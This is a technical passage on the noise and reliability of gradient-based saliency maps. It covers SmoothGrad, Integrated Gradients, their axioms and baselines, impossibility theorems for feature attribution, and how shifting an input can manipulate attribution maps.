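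Two networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy can also have very different gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting weights. The data were Imagenette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the copies reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every pixel's gradient across the copies, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

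$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

| Method, on Imagenette | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

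A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.589 means that the maps of two separately trained copies of a network have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.26, since the shared part supplies only $0.589^2/(1+0.589^2)$ of a map's squared length. Thirty completely unrelated maps would still have an SNR of about 0.18, because averaging 30 maps doesn't cancel all the noise. In one photograph of a golf ball, the regions that individual networks highlighted barely overlapped, although Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand.

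The starting weights are only part of the cause, although the paper's title attributes the noise to initialisation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights but let other random choices vary, such as the order of the training images, the SNR rose only from 0.694 to 0.830. By the same calculation, the typical cosine rose from 0.33 to 0.41, so most of the disagreement remained.

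They also trained 20 small networks for each of many architectures on Fashion-MNIST. Wider layers raised the SNR, roughly with the square root of the width, while extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Noise doesn't seem to require kinks, however, because their VGG-19 on Imagenette used softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, and was about as noisy as the ReLU networks. A smooth function can still curve so quickly that its gradient changes a lot within a tiny distance.

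This kind of noise matters most to scientists who use a classifier to learn about the world. A pathologist who trains a network to predict tumour growth wants to know which tissue features are associated with growth, and a feature highlighted in only one training run in 30 is weak evidence. An engineer checking one particular network, however, needs the map to show any odd set of pixels the network relies on, even if it does so only because of its starting weights.

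### SmoothGrad explains a blurred network

SmoothGrad, the oldest of the repairs, averages the maps of noisy copies of the image. Let *f* be the logit and *g* Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If every noisy copy counts, the average logit around the image *x* defines a blurred function, $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+g)]$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(x+g)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+g)].$$

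The derivative and the average can change places because a ReLU network is continuous and has bounded slopes, and Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. When SmoothGrad keeps the gradients' signs, it estimates the right-hand side, so its expected value is the exact gradient of the blurred logit, which is a different function from the original logit.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spans several stretches of the zigzag, so the slopes of 6 and −4 almost cancel. Blurring therefore removes the zigzag and keeps the trend, leaving a slope between 0.95 and 1.05 everywhere.

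The blur can also produce a nonzero slope where the true slope is zero. If the logit is max(0, *x*) and the input is −0.1, a tiny change in the input has no effect on the logit, so the true slope is zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 16% of the noisy copies land above zero, and SmoothGrad gives a slope of about 0.16. That is correct for the blurred network but not for the original one.

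For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is ten to twenty times the noise in their experiment on fluctuating derivatives. That experiment justifies averaging over images that a person can't tell apart, but SmoothGrad averages over images with visible static. SmoothGrad also uses few samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50, but for the zigzag, an average of 50 samples still has a random error of about 0.7 around the true value of 1.

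"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compared maps by eye on 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. The paper concedes that some of the improvement may come from the noise affecting different textures differently.

Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel of value 0.05 falls below zero in 31% of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error SmoothGrad's "inherent noise", estimates its share at up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling to the valid range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes keeping each noisy image within the range and averaging normalised maps. With either change, the result is no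 longer exactly the gradient of the Gaussian blur.

### Absolute values and squares

The identity fails if a program takes absolute values before averaging. In the zigzag, the absolute slopes, 6 and 4, average 5, which is five times the blurred slope. A zigzag with slopes of 5 and −5 would also score 5, although the logit doesn't rise or fall over any distance longer than 0.02. Taking the absolute value after averaging only hides the sign of the blurred gradient.

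Several methods average squared gradients instead. For any random number *G*,

$$\mathbb{E}[G^2]=(\mathbb{E}[G])^2+\mathrm{Var}[G].$$

The average of the squared gradients equals the square of SmoothGrad's score plus the variance of the gradient. Another method, VarGrad, displays only the variance. For the zigzag, the sum is 1 + 25 = 26, so nearly all of the score comes from the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. Averaging the squares should therefore give a map similar to VarGrad's wherever gradients fluctuate strongly, and the two methods' scores were almost the same in tests by Muzellec and colleagues.

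*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) argues for squaring the gradient. The paper models the network's output as a sum of waves, whose frequencies describe how quickly the output fluctuates as a pixel's value changes, not how quickly the image varies from pixel to pixel. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so the gradient exaggerates rapid fluctuations. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input suppresses them. Together, the two steps favour a middle band of frequencies, which for signed SmoothGrad centres on waves about six times as long as the noise's standard deviation.

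Changing the noise can therefore reverse a ranking. In the plain gradient, the zigzag pixel can score 6 and rank above a pixel with a steady slope of 2. With noise of 0.01, it scores about 1 and ranks below that pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues show similar contradictions in maps of ResNet-50 and warn that a user may pick a noise level just because its picture looks right.

The formula given for squared gradients has the same suppressing factor, $e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2}$ at frequency ω, which seems to be wrong here. If the slope follows a cosine, its square averages to one half however wide the noise is, but the formula predicts a value near zero. The formula would fit a method that smooths the gradients before squaring them. In the two-pixel example, averaging the squared gradients gives 26 for the zigzag pixel and 4 for the other, so the zigzag pixel still ranks first.

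Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to avoid having the user choose the noise level. The first uses the doubtful formula to calculate a standard level for each image or dataset from the overlap between the network's frequencies and the band. The second, SpectralLens, averages over all levels between 0 and 1. Both would make maps more consistent, but so would any fixed convention, and consistency doesn't show that the chosen level suits the question. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that "optimal" refers to the amount of information extracted, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

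### Filtering out the fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, a method that removes high frequencies from the gradient and leaves the image unchanged. For each network and saliency method, they try a range of cut-off frequencies on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one that maximises insertion minus deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, highest saliency scores first, and tracks how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order and tracks how quickly the probability falls.

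On a separate set of 1,280 photographs, ResNet-50 gave these results.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, before → after | µFidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 |

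Filtered SmoothGrad scored close to RISE, which masks random parts of the image thousands of times and scored 0.41. Filtering raised the time for 100 plain gradient maps only from 0.78 to 0.89 seconds, while RISE needed 626 seconds.

Filtering also made most maps steadier when noise was added to the image, although Muzellec and colleagues hadn't chosen the cut-off for that. The change in the plain gradient's map fell from 0.67 to 0.53, while for Integrated Gradients it rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.76. But a steadier map isn't necessarily more faithful, and filtering hardly changed µFidelity, a measure that blanks out random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the classifier's score with the sum of their attributions. Muzellec and colleagues argue that µFidelity is biased towards high frequencies, because random maps with more fine detail score higher on it. Insertion and deletion may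 have the opposite bias, because with a smooth map, insertion adds a whole patch of the object at once, which a classifier can recognise more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. Applying the same filter to randomly generated maps would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness alone.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies they filtered out carry information. They used the filtered gradient to predict how the logit changes when the image changes slightly, and its error was close to that of the full gradient. A map of zeros, a shuffled gradient and random noise all gave much larger errors. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative.

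That conclusion depends on the choice of pixel changes. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3 and 1, and a filter replaces both with their average, 2. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the full and filtered gradients both predict that the logit will rise by 0.4. If the first brightens by 0.1 and the second darkens by 0.1, the full gradient correctly predicts a rise of 0.2, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. For very small changes, no other map can predict the logit better than the full gradient in every direction.

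*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) sorts the detail by scale instead of deleting it. It rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets, small patterns that each have a position and a size, and differentiates the logit with respect to the strength of each one. The maps separate coarse outlines from fine texture, so a viewer can see whether the network relies on an elephant's contour or the texture of its skin. The gradient still fluctuates between nearby images, so the method also averages over noisy copies or along a path.

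### Averaging over networks

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network's weights instead of the image and average the resulting maps. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. They report that the two methods significantly outperform the baselines on several criteria and need no fine-tuning. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats NoiseGrad, FusionGrad and SmoothGrad as ways of reducing noise by adding noise.

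As with SmoothGrad, averaging signed gradients over many sets of weights gives the gradient of the average logit of all those networks. A NoiseGrad map therefore explains an ensemble of copies of the network with slightly perturbed weights.

Woerl and colleagues average over separate training runs instead. Averaging reduces independent noise by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 runs raise the SNR about 5.5-fold and 50 runs about 7-fold, which brings the SNR of every method they tested above 1. NoiseGrad needs far less compute, but it samples only around one trained network, so it probably keeps many of that run's peculiarities. SmoothGrad has the same limitation. In the table above, adding it to Integrated Gradients did not raise the SNR for any of the three architectures.

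Averaging maps over training runs suits the pathologist, who cares more about the tissue than about any one network, but not an engineer who must explain a decision made by one deployed network. The committee of networks may give a different label, and its averaged map can hide the unusual pixels that caused the deployed network's mistake. Averaging also keeps every bias that the runs share, such as those from the architecture or the training data.

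### Training a smoother network

Changing the network can also make its true gradient less noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images sharpened the gradients of a small MNIST network and of Inception, and that applying SmoothGrad afterwards helped further.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use adversarial training, which alters each training image within a small budget to raise the network's error as much as possible and then teaches the network the correct label. They motivate it with a single unit, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient can change by at most

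$$\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

between two inputs *x* and *x′*. Less curvature in *H* and smaller weights thus give steadier maps. The bound needs an activation with limited curvature, so it doesn't cover a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

The comparison covers three versions of each network: an ordinary one (N), one with adversarial training (A), and one that also blurs its internal activation maps after the first block of layers (G). Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better.

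| Plain gradient | Accuracy, N / A / G | Sparsity, N / A / G | Output instability, N / A / G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3% | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8% | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6% | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when noise was added to the image, but less stable relative to the logits. The internal blur recovered some of that stability. The ordinary network still had the lowest output instability on all three datasets, including with Integrated Gradients, so the blur improved output stability only compared with adversarial training alone.

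The trade-off is worst on Imagenette, where accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points while sparsity rose from 0.51 to 0.54. The cleaner map also can't explain what the original network did, because retraining produces a different network. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only on images that all three versions classified correctly, which leaves out the cases where their decisions differ most clearly. They report no loss of faithfulness, and 65 participants rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings measure how convincing the maps are, not whether the gradients of robust networks mark the right features.

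### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing can distort an explanation, which they call an "explanation gap". ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and a method such as Grad-CAM gets a smooth map by replacing the network with a simpler surrogate. In their view, a noisy map is faithful when the function itself is noisy, and they propose reducing the network's own high frequencies instead of smoothing the map.

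Defenders of the blurred slope can answer that people look at saliency maps to learn the effect of pixel changes larger than a thousandth. If the zigzag pixel increases by 0.1, the logit rises by 0.1. The blurred slope of 1 predicts this correctly, while the plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.6 or a fall of 0.4.

This argument has an exact form. Integration by parts turns the blurred gradient into

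$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[g\,f(x+g)],$$

which is the slope of the best straight-line fit, by least squares, to the logits of the noisy copies. Among all linear descriptions of the network at that noise level, signed SmoothGrad is the most accurate. The plain gradient is the most accurate as the noise shrinks to zero. Neither is more faithful in general, and a claim of faithfulness needs a scale attached to it.

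The best linear description may still be a poor one. The logits of the same noisy copies can be used to check this, because the map explains a share $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f_\sigma(x)\rVert^2/\mathrm{Var}[f(x+g)]$ of their variance. For the zigzag, this share is about a third at a noise level of 0.01 and 98% at 0.1, although the two maps are almost identical. A low share would mean that the clean picture leaves out most of what the network does at that scale. A high share supports the map only as a description of how the network responds to random static, and viewers usually want to know about other changes, such as removing the animal.

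## A zero gradient for a feature that matters

Even a gradient without any noise can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. The plain gradient and gradient times input therefore both give the feature a score of zero, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. SmoothGrad helps little unless many of its noisy copies of the input have *x* below 1.

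Saturation also occurs when two features each supply enough evidence on their own. Suppose a "cat" score is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how visible the left and right ears are. When both ears are fully visible, both values are 1 and both derivatives are zero. Covering one ear doesn't change the score either.

The zero gradient correctly describes sensitivity but not contribution, which Integrated Gradients aims to measure.

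### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the slope of *f* is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In the cat example, each ear gets a score of 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method because it satisfies a list of properties, or axioms.

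| Axiom | Requirement | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | Fails |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Holds |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | Holds |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | Fails |
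| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores | Holds |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | Holds |

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write *F* for the network's output and move from the baseline *x′* to the input *x* along the straight line *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*). The output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}.$$

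Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*) on the left and the sum of the features' Integrated Gradients scores on the right. This equality, called completeness, implies Sensitivity (a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, all other scores are zero and that feature receives the whole difference.

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance that LRP and DeepLIFT lack. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function of two inputs in different ways. At the input (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other.

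The axioms don't single out one method as firmly as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper. They cite a theorem that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. But they also note that averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method, for example, switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to *x*₁, while Shapley–Shubik attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

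The proof of completeness also needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the path. The original paper required this only for almost every point in the input space, and Lerma and Lucas later showed that this isn't enough. The function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a kink along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it has no gradient anywhere on that path. Software still returns a value there, but the value depends on how the function is written. The scores are (0, 1) if the maximum is written as *x*₂ + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and (1, 0) if it is written as *x*₁ + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). The scores add up correctly in each case, but implementation invariance and symmetry both fail. Such paths are rare in photographs, though they could occur in data where many features have equal values.

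Wang and colleagues warn that the axioms are desirable but may not be enough for a useful explanation. Completeness alone gives one equation for thousands of unknown scores, and dividing the output equally among all pixels would satisfy it.

### What the baseline decides

For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the gradient is *w* everywhere on the path, so feature *i* receives $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, because their derivation has an extra factor of α inside the integral. If *f*(*x*) = 3*x*, moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6, so completeness requires a score of 6, but their formula gives 3. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, since halving every score leaves the rescaled map unchanged.

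The linear formula also shows how much a pixel's score depends on the baseline. A dark pixel with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 2 scores 0.4 from a black baseline (0), −0.6 from mid-grey (0.5) and −1.6 from white (1). All three scores are correct, because each is the change in output when the pixel goes from that baseline to 0.2. A black object therefore scores zero from a black baseline, whatever its weights.

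The factor $x_i-x'_i$ makes the input's outline appear in the map, and if the baseline is another photograph, that photograph's outline appears too.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero output isn't enough on its own, because a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero. Attribution scores measured from that baseline would partly describe the microscope. The researchers suggest a black image, and mention that random noise also contains no object. But black can be evidence too, as the colour of the fur is in a photograph of a black cat.

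*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests how often the choice of baseline matters. It scores 16,384 routes through an MNIST network instead of pixels, using black, grey, white and the average digit image as baselines. On the vast majority of images, almost all routes kept their sign when the baseline changed, but on a few images almost all of them flipped. This happened only when the activation for the image lay between the activations for the two baselines. Completeness suggests a reason. If the output is 5 for the image, 2 for black and 8 for white, the scores must add up to 3 with the black baseline and −3 with the white one.

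### Noise collected along the path

Integrated Gradients averages many gradients, but this is only guaranteed to cancel the noise when there is a single feature. In that case, the integral depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. With many features, only the sum of the scores is determined by those two outputs, so individual scores can have large errors that cancel in the sum.

Suppose the output is *x*₁ + *z*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *z* is a fine zigzag that stays between −0.025 and 0.025 and has slopes of 5 and −5. Suppose also that *z*(0) = 0 and that *z* has slope 5 at 0. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always zero, so the gradient is always (6, −5). These are also the Integrated Gradients scores, and they add up to 1, as completeness requires. But setting *x*₂ back to zero would change the output by at most 0.025.

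The problem disappears if the path moves *x*₁ from 0 to 1 first and then moves *x*₂, because it crosses the zigzag many times and the slopes cancel. The scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are within 0.025 of 1 and 0, respectively.

Approximating the integral with a finite number of steps adds another error. For the saturating function above, the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.993 with 300, instead of 1. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the correct total and to use more steps if they don't. This check is useful, but it can't detect errors that cancel between pixels. If the total should be 1, scores of 6 and −5 would pass.

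### One score, opposite behaviour

At *x* = 2, Integrated Gradients gives the saturating feature a score of 1, yet raising or lowering the feature slightly has no effect on the output. Someone who used the score to decide what to change would be wrong. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake is unavoidable for a large class of methods.

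The class contains every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here has a weaker meaning than in the table: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both belong to the class. (SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders, as Shapley–Shubik does, and usually over many baselines.)

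The theorems concern how a model's output changes when one feature changes within a fixed distance of its current value. One such question, which researchers call recourse, is whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of a loan. Another is whether the output changes at all in response to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. In it, a feature has the value 2 and the baseline is 0, and the question is how the function behaves between 1.5 and 2.5. Each row of the table describes a function that joins the listed points with straight lines.

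| Behaviour near 2 | Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Falling | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The function's behaviour near 2 doesn't determine this score, because the function can bend between 2 and the baseline to produce any score. If functions of other features are added to the output, this feature's score stays the same by linearity.

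Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any local behaviour and any score, under two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the range in question, and the set of models must include functions that change slope in this way. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

To state the consequence, they treat the user as running a statistical test that sees only the scores. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising a model of the first kind, such as a rising one, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising one of the second kind. Since a rising and a falling model can have identical scores, the test must treat them alike, and

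$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin flip reaches 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem therefore limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that is a different claim, and Integrated Gradients does satisfy both completeness and linearity.

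### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem covers the worst model in a rich class, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is a random Gaussian number. They claim that at *x* = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models. The proof requires the baseline values to average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. With *n* = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, which meets the stated conditions, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

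They also claim that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. This holds if "sufficiently small" can depend on the model. For any range fixed in advance, a rich class of models includes functions that are flat at the input but rise steeply within that range, and the gradient does not detect the rise. The gradient can still distinguish some functions that Integrated Gradients cannot, such as the rising and falling functions in the table, which have different gradients at 2 but the same Integrated Gradients score.

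Their experiments tested networks trained in the ordinary way on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset, took 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction to find the network's true behaviour. Then they checked how well each method's scores predicted that behaviour. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

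The tabular results are good evidence that the theorem matters in practice. The image results are harder to interpret, because each test concerned a single pixel, which usually has little effect on the output. Most MNIST pixels are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't distinguish between them because it gives them all a score of exactly zero. The gradient's failure on these local tests also suggests that the slope at the exact image is a poor guide to the effect of even a 10% change, as one would expect if the slope fluctuates strongly.

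### Testing the question directly

Despite the theorems, complete and linear scores still divide the difference between two outputs among the features, which is useful to someone who wants that division for a particular baseline. The scores can also help people decide what to investigate. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a chemistry network received identical scores despite having different neighbours. When they examined the network, they found that its design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

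But for a question about changes, it's safer to make the change and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test for whether a feature affects the output within a range of length δ. It assumes that the output changes by at most *L* per unit of the feature. If the feature changes the output by at least ε somewhere in the range, then *n* random trials detect this with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

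and the test never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92%. (The formula assumes that the largest effect isn't at the edge of the range. If it is, each trial is half as likely to find it, and five trials give 67%.)

The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. A hospital that only wants to know whether the watermark affects a diagnosis can replace it with the surrounding background on a set of X-rays and compare the network's outputs before and after. This takes two evaluations per image, but the network must still process the edited image as it would a normal X-ray.

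### New paths and new baselines

Most fixes for Integrated Gradients change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with small derivatives first, Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to stay close to realistic images. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) instead defines distance by how strongly the explained network responds, and searches for a path that avoids regions with large gradients.

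*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the straight path is noisy because it introduces broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate. The proposed method uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, then introduces the strongest first. In the default setting, the strongest pattern is complete 40% of the way along the path, and a pattern a tenth as strong begins to appear only after 54%.

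They report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods on several image benchmarks. They acknowledge that their path is optimal only for reconstructing the image with few patterns, which doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. In the zigzag example, the difference between input and baseline is the row (1, 1), which is a single pattern, so the new path is the same straight line as before and the scores remain 6 and −5.

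Choosing a new path from the same baseline doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem either. Paths give a feature different scores only when features interact, and in the functions used for the proof, each feature contributes separately.

Other repairs change the baseline. Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, so a black pixel no longer scores zero automatically. For a linear model, this gives the same scores as using the average image as the baseline, so the scores depend on which dataset the baselines come from.

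Averaging over the wrong baselines can bring saturation back. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines on the straight line between the original baseline and the input, and proves that this equals a single integral that gives more weight to gradients near the input. For the saturating function, baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2 give an average score of 0.25 instead of 1, because many of them already lie on the flat part. The shortfall of 0.75 equals the average output along the path minus the output at the original baseline, as the paper's formula predicts.

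*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of information by the network's prediction instead of by an image. The method gradually changes the input to move the predicted probabilities towards equal values for all classes, and integrates the gradient of the logit along the way. This avoids having to choose a black, white or grey image. However, the probabilities can also be equal because the evidence for different classes is balanced, and a small adversarial change may equalise them while leaving the object in place. The method penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which should make such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

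Across six ImageNet architectures, FRInGe improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which takes the size of the scores into account. Martino and Tschiatschek describe it only as competitive on infidelity and on tests that add or remove pixels. Kim and colleagues used a different mix of tests, including retraining and object localisation, so the two sets of results don't establish which repair is better. The repairs could be compared more directly on functions with known interactions, such as the zigzag, by checking each feature's score against the effect of resetting that feature.

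## Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Gradient times input doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it treats zero as the absence of a feature, and the meaning of zero depends on the units. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for every extra degree of temperature. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives the temperature a score of 40. In kelvin, the same temperature is 293, so the score becomes 586, although the prediction is the same.

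### A constant shift of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the zero point of an image moves. For example, a linear model of two pixels with weights (2, −1) and bias 0 gives an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Adding (1, 3) to the input lowers the weighted sum by 1, and raising the bias to 1 restores the output to 1.

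| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

In a deeper network, only the biases of the first layer have to change. If *m* is added to every image, a first-layer unit with weights *w* and bias *b* needs the bias *b* − *w* · *m* instead, and all later layers then receive the same activations as before.

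Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built an equivalent network for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline but identical ones with a black baseline, which shifted from 0 to −1 with the digits. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

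They propose a new axiom, input invariance, which requires a map to respond to a transformation of the input only as the network does. They then show that a black baseline can fail it too. If the shift is a checkerboard instead of a constant grey, a uniform baseline no longer matches it, and the checkerboard appears in the map. One can even work out the shift that produces any desired map *s* under gradient times input:

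$$m=\frac{s}{\nabla f(x)}-x.$$

Getting the scores (3, 3) from the two-pixel model requires a shift of (0.5, −4). The input becomes (1.5, −3), the bias becomes −5 and the output is still 1. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map for a digit, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. It didn't appear in those of PatternAttribution, because that method relies on covariances in the data, which a constant shift doesn't change.

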